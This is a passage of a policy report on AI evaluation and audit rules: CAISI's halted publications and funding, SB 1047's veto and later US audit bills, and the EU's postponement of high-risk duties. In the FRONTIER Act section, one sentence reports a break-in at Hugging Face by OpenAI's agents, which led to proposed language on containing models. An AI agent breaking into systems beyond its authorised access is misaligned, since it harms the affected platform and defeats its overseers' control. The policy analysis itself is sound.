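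The Journal tied the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is a real reason for secrecy, because attackers can use a detailed account of how a model would help them. But it applies much less to comparisons of Chinese and American models or descriptions of how to run a test fairly, which can often leave out the dangerous details.

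Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), arguing that open findings help later researchers and the developers of models and benchmarks. He also cited CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, which had shown American businesses the security flaws in Chinese models. The halt therefore covered work that the administration had added to CAISI's mandate a year earlier.

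The centre had not resumed publishing its assessments by 8 November 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Congress had begun asking in August why the assessments had stopped, the report adds.

Without the assessments, outsiders cannot use CAISI's tests to check a developer's claims about its model, and other evaluators cannot compare their results with the government's. Transformer points to a possible sign of how little now reaches the public. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. But developers decide whom to credit in these documents, and CAISI may have found fewer flaws or reported them privately.

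CAISI's findings also seem to have had little influence inside government. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June, but was only peripherally involved in the decision. Evaluations kept inside government can still be very useful if officials act on them, but CAISI lost its public readers without gaining much influence over officials.

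### The second renaming

The third name reflects research policy less than the second did, because CAISI became CAISSI as part of a general change of vocabulary. President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page on the agency's AI work, had been updated with the new term by 30 September 2026.

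A change in who supervises the centre could matter more. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The arrangement was informal and the sources anonymous, so it is too early to say how it affects the centre's conclusions. Outsiders would also struggle to notice any effect now that publication has stopped.

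### Money and staff

The centre has always been small. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in the 2026 fiscal year. It also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The Institute for Progress counts half of that loan toward each of 2025 and 2026, which brings the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million.

The loan came before the June 2025 renaming, and its stated purpose was to develop ways to evaluate models for dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities with both civilian and harmful uses. The old institute's testing money carried over to CAISI, but the loan was temporary. Without new funding, the centre would have only its appropriation once the loan ran out.

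The Institute for Progress estimates the full cost of a technical employee at around $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and $15 million for about 43, with nothing left for computing power or outside contracts. Transformer reports that the British institute had more than three times CAISI's staff in mid-2026. CAISI's staff included Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research on OpenAI's models and still held the title of head of AI safety.

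Two published comparisons of CAISI's funding with UK AISI's differ because they use different American totals. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, counting only the $10 million appropriation. Transformer gives UK AISI almost six times CAISI's funding, using an American total of $15 million that includes the year's share of the loan. The comparisons imply British budgets of about $80 million and just under $90 million, which is consistent with the £66 million a year that Brundage and colleagues report for UK AISI (about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound).

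The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the AI Action Plan on tracking and preparing for advanced AI. The largest item is developing evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million. Monitoring AI progress and running the tests would cost $13.7 million, distributing findings and working with industry and standards bodies would cost $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government would cost $3.5 million. The rest would go to support staff, computing, contracts and other overheads. A smaller version of the centre, with basic evaluations and little capacity for secondary tasks, would cost $26 million.

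These figures are rough. The think tank based them on staffing at bodies such as UK AISI and on conversations with members of leading evaluation organisations, which would probably benefit from a larger CAISI. Still, the administration's own 2027 budget request was $27 million, very close to the estimate for the smaller version. It included $16 million to expand rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The Institute for Progress notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so it does not reflect the alarm those models caused.

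In late June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish the centre by statute, giving it a more secure place in law than a budget request or an appropriation can. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

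The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million, the figure in the draft Great American AI Act, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman also supported a higher figure. Transformer attributes the limit to a House rule that bars such bills from authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, then $20 million.

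The bill would make it harder for a later Commerce Secretary to abolish CAISI. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that it would give the centre a little more money to do what it was already doing. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST or get more powers. In the meantime, developers could still refuse the centre's tests or ignore its advice.

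### What the British renaming shows about names

The British government removed "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, almost four months before the United States did. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said its work "won't change". But his department announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, worried that this left a range of harms without attention.

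Other observers also thought the change was substantive. Fortune (2025) reported that the renamed institute still studied some security risks but had stopped monitoring societal ones such as misinformation and bias. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described a turn away from AI safety and towards American priorities. It also credited the institute with extensive testing, on subjects from chemical and biological risks to manipulation and effects on society, and with a leading role in the international network.

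The American and British institutes fared differently after similar name changes. Both governments replaced "safety" with terms closer to security and innovation, and both lost interest in bias. Yet the British institute has far more money and staff, and Transformer judges it more influential, although neither institute has regulatory powers. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In both countries, the new name reflected which subjects had fallen out of favour more than it reflected the size of the budget. Two institutes are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways, but the British case shows that a government can drop the word "safety" without reducing its testing of dangerous capabilities.

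### Retreat or continuity

People disagreed from the start about what the renaming of the US institute meant. Carvao (2025) saw it as a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie of ARI welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission and attributed it to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public.

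Evidence from the first year suggests that the testing of dangerous capabilities continued. CAISI kept its main risk areas, signed agreements with more developers and published its work on foreign models. The administration also asked Congress for more money. As Biderman's comment suggests, the institute might well have lost more if it had insisted on keeping the word "safety" and all its old subjects.

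Carvao's concern about public accountability looks stronger after June 2026, because an institute that tests models but cannot publish the results gives the public no independent check on developers' claims. But Carvao had expected accountability to lose out to speed and competitiveness, whereas the reported reason for halting publication was a fear that powerful models would help attackers. The administration was taking the risks more seriously when it stopped publication. Greater official concern about AI can therefore increase the government's own demand for evaluations while leaving other researchers with fewer published results.

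### Which research lost its user

In March 2025, the institute stopped using research on fairness and on identifying synthetic content. The change was discouraging for people planning such work, though the consortium's terms had offered them little money. Some of them may find a new user in the group that NIST runs with IARPA, if they can make their work useful to intelligence analysts.

Support for research on deception and loss of control is less certain. Lutnick's list of tasks left out this research for American models, and the AI Action Plan restored part of it. With about $15 million a year, CAISI could do little of what the plan's longer list recommended. The Institute for Progress estimates that even a centre with $26 million couldn't collaborate on this research with DARPA, the defence research agency that the plan names as a partner. The main obstacle for these researchers is therefore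 the centre's budget rather than its name.

Cyber, biological and chemical evaluations kept their funding and their official user but lost their public readers. Daily work may be much the same for CAISI's own staff. The change mostly hurts people outside, such as a university group that would have reused a test, or a company that would have read the DeepSeek reports when choosing between models. Those readers did not pay for the research, so their loss does not appear in any budget.

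Some work connected with the centre still reaches the public through its partners. On 28 October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported the release of DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale AI that should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. In July, NIST also opened a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which provides exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Other researchers can use a published benchmark, but it does not replace the government's own assessment of a particular model, especially one that CAISSI tested before release with access few outsiders have.

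## The veto of SB 1047 and the audits that were never required

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest AI models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. As of December 2026, no American law in force requires an outside audit of a frontier model. Illinois has enacted a requirement that starts in 2028, and a bill in Congress would impose a stronger one.

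### What the bill required of developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, while the cost thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

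The developer's duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also counted harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

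Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The bill required the protocol to include a testing procedure and to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could reasonably cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. These duties alone would have created some demand for evaluations, but a developer could have met them with its own staff.

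### The audit clause

The audit clause was a late addition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed third-party audits in its 2024 amendments, with a start date of 2028. By the time the bill passed, the start date had moved up to 1 January 2026.

The developer would have retained an auditor each year and, since the bill named no other source of money, would presumably have paid for the audit. Auditors would have had guaranteed customers, but also a reason to please them. The Government Operations Agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules on auditors' independence and methods, so the first year's audits could have taken place before the rules existed. Until then, auditors would have had to follow "best practices", though the field had few. The state's rules would also have had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI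 Safety Institute, federal bodies that the Trump administration redirected in 2025.

The bill would have required the auditor to check whether the developer was complying with its duties and to sign a report assessing the steps the developer had taken, identifying any failures and recommending improvements. The report would also have had to examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority.

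The clause gave the auditor access to unredacted materials as necessary, but it did not expressly mention access to the model. An auditor might therefore have done much of the work by reading documents and interviewing staff. But to comply, a developer also had to avoid releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and an auditor would have found that hard to judge without knowing whether the developer's tests were any good. People who design evaluations would probably have helped with these audits, perhaps as subcontractors to a larger audit firm.

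The bill required the developer to publish the auditor's report and send it to the state's attorney general, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The attorney general could demand the full version. An auditor could not delay a release, but the attorney general could sue for a court order against the developer, and for penalties if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first such violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, which would be $10 million for a $100 million training run.

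The federal government estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded similar thresholds, so SB 1047 might have produced only about a dozen audit reports a year at first. That would still have been a lot for a field with a few hundred full-time people.

### Newsom's reasons and the replies

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

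Newsom did not mention the audit clause. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might need its own rules if Congress failed to act. But he wanted those rules to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he cited the US AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance on national security risks as an example of such work.

Wiener replied that the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi answered the veto message point by point. Newsom wanted to regulate AI by how it is used, but thezvi argued that developers have to make such systems safe in the first place, since nobody can enforce limits on what users later do with an unsafe one.

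Newsom was right that the bill would have missed cheaper models. The state could have lowered the compute threshold, but not the $100 million cost threshold. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. But that gap is a better reason to prefer a broader law than to prefer no law. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a law that also selected developers by training compute, along with revenue, so the choice of thresholds probably doesn't explain his decision on its own. His appeal to federal guidance has held up poorly, since the institute's main guide to misuse risks was still a draft in August 2025.

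### What the veto took from evaluators

When a president revokes an order, researchers can list the duties that ended. SB 1047's audits had not begun, so the veto ended no contracts made under the bill. Instead, it affected later decisions. An evaluator may have decided not to hire two auditors, or an investor may have turned down a new audit firm, but people rarely announce such decisions.

Little public evidence links any particular hire or investment to SB 1047. In its 2023 plan, Apollo Research openly assumed that regulations would require outside audits, but it published the plan before the bill existed, and the plan did not depend on California. The plan is evidence that evaluators expected compulsory audits somewhere, but it doesn't show how many of them prepared for the audits SB 1047 would have required.

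The direct loss was probably modest, because the audit clause entered the bill only months before the veto and nobody could be sure the governor would sign. The loss of the state's audit rules may have mattered more. California would have had to define what an independent audit of a frontier developer involved by January 2027, and evaluators elsewhere could have used that definition.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

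On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Wiener had tailored it to win the governor's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). The law applies to developers of models above a compute threshold and requires more detail from those with annual revenue above $500 million.

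Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers safety plans, incidents and whistleblowers. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports, and send assessments of those risks to the state. Companies and the public can report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the day SB 1047's audits would have begun, but it does not require audits.

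New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar to California's SB 53 and also doesn't require audits. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that RAISE lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's limit stays at $1 million.

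The two laws give outside researchers and evaluators more to examine through published frameworks and risk reports. But both let a developer assess its own risks, and neither requires it to pay anyone to check its assessment, so evaluators have no guaranteed customers.

### How audits returned in Illinois and California

Illinois restored the missing audit requirement on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Parts of the audit clause match SB 1047 almost word for word. The auditor must recommend how the developer can improve "its policies and processes for ensuring compliance", and must assess internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel".

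However, the Illinois audit is narrower than SB 1047's. It covers compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so a developer with a weak one could follow it and receive a good audit. SB 1047's auditor would also have checked duties set by the state, including the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. DLA Piper also notes that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, a right California's attorney general would have had.

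California took a different approach in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813. The law requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO.

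*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme voluntary and traces it to a recommendation by the governor's expert panel on AI. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. California is therefore deciding who counts as a competent auditor before it decides whether anyone must hire one. SB 813 may still help evaluators in a smaller way. It lets a court treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence when someone sues over harm from an AI system, so a developer worried about lawsuits may want an audit on file.

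Virginia has gone no further than study. Its SB 384 directs state officials to examine whether a system of verification organisations would be feasible.

### Federal attempts to pre-empt state law

Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law on the same subject. Pre-emption threatens evaluators in particular because the only enacted audit requirement is a state one. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act were pre-empted where they conflicted with federal regulation.

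None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the FTC can erase state laws. Still, federal pressure may affect a law without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Whether or not the suits caused the change, people who had prepared to do that testing lost the demand they had expected.

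### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Congress then considered federal audits in exchange for limits on state law. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office explains that the centre then called CAISI would license IVOs, and that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one. The IVO would check whether a developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The second task went beyond the Illinois law and requires people who can measure what a model can do.

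The draft provided for audits twice a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. It also protected IVOs from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Small evaluators might otherwise refuse the work, since a single lawsuit could ruin them. But the protection also leaves auditors with less to lose from a careless report, so the quality of audits would depend heavily on the government's willingness to revoke licences.

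In return, the draft would have imposed a three-year pre-emption of state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum, Roll Call reported. More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the pre-emption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Some Republicans in Congress objected too, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called pre-emption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

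The sponsors revised the draft's rules for frontier models and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two levels of outside checking:

- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would need an independent compliance audit every year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to assess continuously whether its precautions were adequate. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time.

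Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Under SB 1047, by contrast, an auditor's warning could have stopped a model only if the attorney general went to court.

The bill also narrowed pre-emption to new state obligations on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reporting. The narrower pre-emption won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, but still covered the subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked that state laws stay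 in place until their federal replacements are ready. If Illinois's requirement lapsed on the day the bill passed, there could be a period with no required audits while federal officials took up to 180 days to write the licensing rules.

Anton Leicht, who had warned that evaluations lose influence when alarming results change nothing, thought the bill "actually worth going for". Some other praise came from groups with a stake in outside verification. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, but expected that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift".

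| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yearly from 2026 |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, with state-designated auditors |
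| Great American AI Act | Draft; the FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier-model rules | Twice a year, by licensed IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee, under revision | Yearly, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers |

### Prospects after the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, pushed in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models. He was responding to a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would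 have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won both houses in November 2026. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan one. So far Trahan has moved her bill closer to the position of pre-emption's critics. On 19 November she published an outline calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. Broadband Breakfast describes the FRONTIER Act as the leading bill in the new House, and asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

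That question has no obvious answer for audits, because Illinois requires a compliance audit of every large frontier developer it covers, while the federal bill would add a deeper assessment of only the richest companies. A court might find the Illinois law stricter in one respect and weaker in another. A floor would at least let states try tougher audits, and evaluators would no longer depend on a single legislature.

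The president can still veto a bill, and the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Federal audits look more likely than they did in 2024, but an evaluator would be unwise to hire staff on the assumption that they will be required.

### Did the veto end demand for audits or delay it?

The argument that the veto ended demand for audits rests on the lack of paid work since then. SB 1047 would have required its first audits in 2026, but American law has required none so far, and the earliest compulsory ones are due in 2028. A small firm that opened in 2024 to audit California's developers would have had to survive more than three years without a customer legally required to hire it. If it closed, Illinois passed its law too late to help.

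The evidence is stronger that the veto delayed the legal requirement and changed its form. Illinois legislators reused much of the clause, and Newsom, who had rejected the audit mandate, later signed a law to identify qualified auditors. Members of both parties in Congress have sponsored legislation for broader audits than SB 1047's. The two-year gap between SB 1047's start date and Illinois's somewhat overstates the delay, because California's first audits would have begun before the state had to write its rules for them. If SB 1047 had become law, the 2025 executive order would probably have put it at risk too.

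The surviving proposals would affect safety research differently because they need different skills. An accountant or a lawyer could do much of an Illinois audit, which compares a company's conduct with its own written promises. The FRONTIER Act's assessments would need researchers who can tell whether those promises are enough, and only these assessments would create much demand for new ways of testing models.

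## How the European Union delayed some duties and kept others

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, by 12 to 16 months. It kept the duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. The delay therefore mainly affected people who had prepared to assess individual products, while researchers who test models for dangerous abilities still had a European user for their work.

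### Two kinds of testing in the AI Act

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk based on its use or its role in a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, which include hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. A system falls under Annex I if it is a safety component of a product that needs a third-party assessment under one of those laws.

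The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, would examine the training data for bias and test the tool's accuracy against measures chosen in advance.

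Much of this work would never have reached independent evaluators. A company that sells a hiring tool can assess it with its own staff. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. Outside assessment is more common for products, and only bodies that a national authority has designated may carry it out.

The Act's other testing duty applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including through red-teaming, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Evaluating a general-purpose model requires finding out what it could do for people with any purpose, whereas a hiring tool only has to be checked for its stated purpose. This makes the evaluation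 of general-purpose models much closer to the work of METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research.

### From the Paris summit to the Digital Omnibus

European leaders changed their tone on AI regulation at the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI and promised to cut red tape. On the summit's second day, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal, saying it expected no agreement. It withdrew the proposal later that year.

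The directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people sue over harm from AI. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and in some cases could have presumed that the company's fault caused the system's harmful output. A company expecting such lawsuits would have had a reason to keep good test records, even though the directive did not require any tests. Part of that incentive survives in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026. But that law deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, so it offers little to someone rejected by a biased hiring tool.

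On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act. It said consultations had revealed delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies, and a lack of harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give companies following them a presumption of compliance with the matching law. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other help were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, removed the link to the Commission's confirmation and made the final deadlines fixed start dates.

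### What the EU adopted

Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June and, in a press release carried in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, called the law a step towards a more competitive single market. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

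The table lists the main dates from the original Act and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

| Duty or power | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
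| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

For some systems, the postponement could become a permanent exemption. Under the Act's grace period, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without a new assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without the assessment it would have needed under the old date. Software changes often, so many tools will probably lose this protection, but the later date gives companies another 16 months to qualify for it.

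The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add similar requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, it may limit the AI Act's requirements where an existing product law already has matching ones.

Other parts of the law increased the need for testing. An independent online guide titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the law rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibited practices. The new bans cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A general image generator can violate the bans if it foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and its safeguards are inadequate, so its provider has good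 reason to test those safeguards. The law's preamble allows for red-teaming to check compliance with the ban on child sexual abuse material, where national law permits it.

### How late standards became a reason for delay

In May 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standards. The first deadline was April 2025, but in the second quarter of that year the Commission moved it to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin. In a September 2025 presentation, published in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the responsible committee projected that the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Even on that schedule, companies would have had almost no time to apply them before the duties began.

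The committee attributed its slow progress to the difficulty of the subject, the need for agreement among participants from more than 20 countries, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, adds that the standards organisations had limited resources and that existing international work did not cover some of the Act's requirements. These are ordinary reasons for a new kind of standard to run late, but some of the companies that took part in the drafting also stood to gain from a delay. The Commission's original trigger would have given them a further reason to go slowly, and one advantage of the fixed dates is that they avoid this.

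In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up their work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group that would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, the bodies could skip the usual formal vote and leave remaining comments for the next version. They aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026.

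They published the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. It sets out a quality management system, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI. A company could follow it closely and still not know how to measure bias in a hiring tool, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything". A standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the European Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

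In the same month, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed these subjects as under development:

- risk management
- bias
- the quality and governance of datasets
- cybersecurity
- logging, transparency and human oversight
- methods for evaluating computer vision
- the framework for conformity assessment

The unfinished drafts included most of the standards that would tell someone what to test and how. When EU lawmakers changed the dates, they wrote that missing standards, guidance and authorities put the duties' effective start at risk and could raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also lists companies' need for standards among the reasons for the postponement.

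The delay hurt the people writing the standards less than most others. Companies can still use their work, because the duties remain in law with definite dates. If the writers meet their target, companies will have nearly a year to prepare before December 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that ANEC, a European consumer organisation, had worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. That work would have been wasted if the EU had repealed the high-risk rules instead of postponing them.

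### Who had prepared for the first dates

Companies that sell testing and certification had planned for August 2026. SGS's *EU unveils AI omnibus* (2026), a marketing page from a large inspection company, offered "AI readiness assessments" and reviews of gaps in clients' compliance. It advised customers to reduce their risks by preparing early instead of waiting for the deadlines. The advice may have been sound, but SGS stood to earn money from it, and a client that followed it paid for the work at least a year earlier than a competitor that waited.

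Specialist assessors also could not begin official work until governments had designated them. Hanane Taidi, head of TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to appoint the necessary authorities. If the original date had been kept, a company might have been legally required to obtain an assessment that nobody was authorised to carry out.

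The Omnibus is meant to reduce assessment delays. Assessors can submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and certain product laws. Bodies already designated under those product laws may assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months, under certain conditions. These changes favour established product-testing companies over new AI specialists, who have no earlier designation.

### Arguments over the delay

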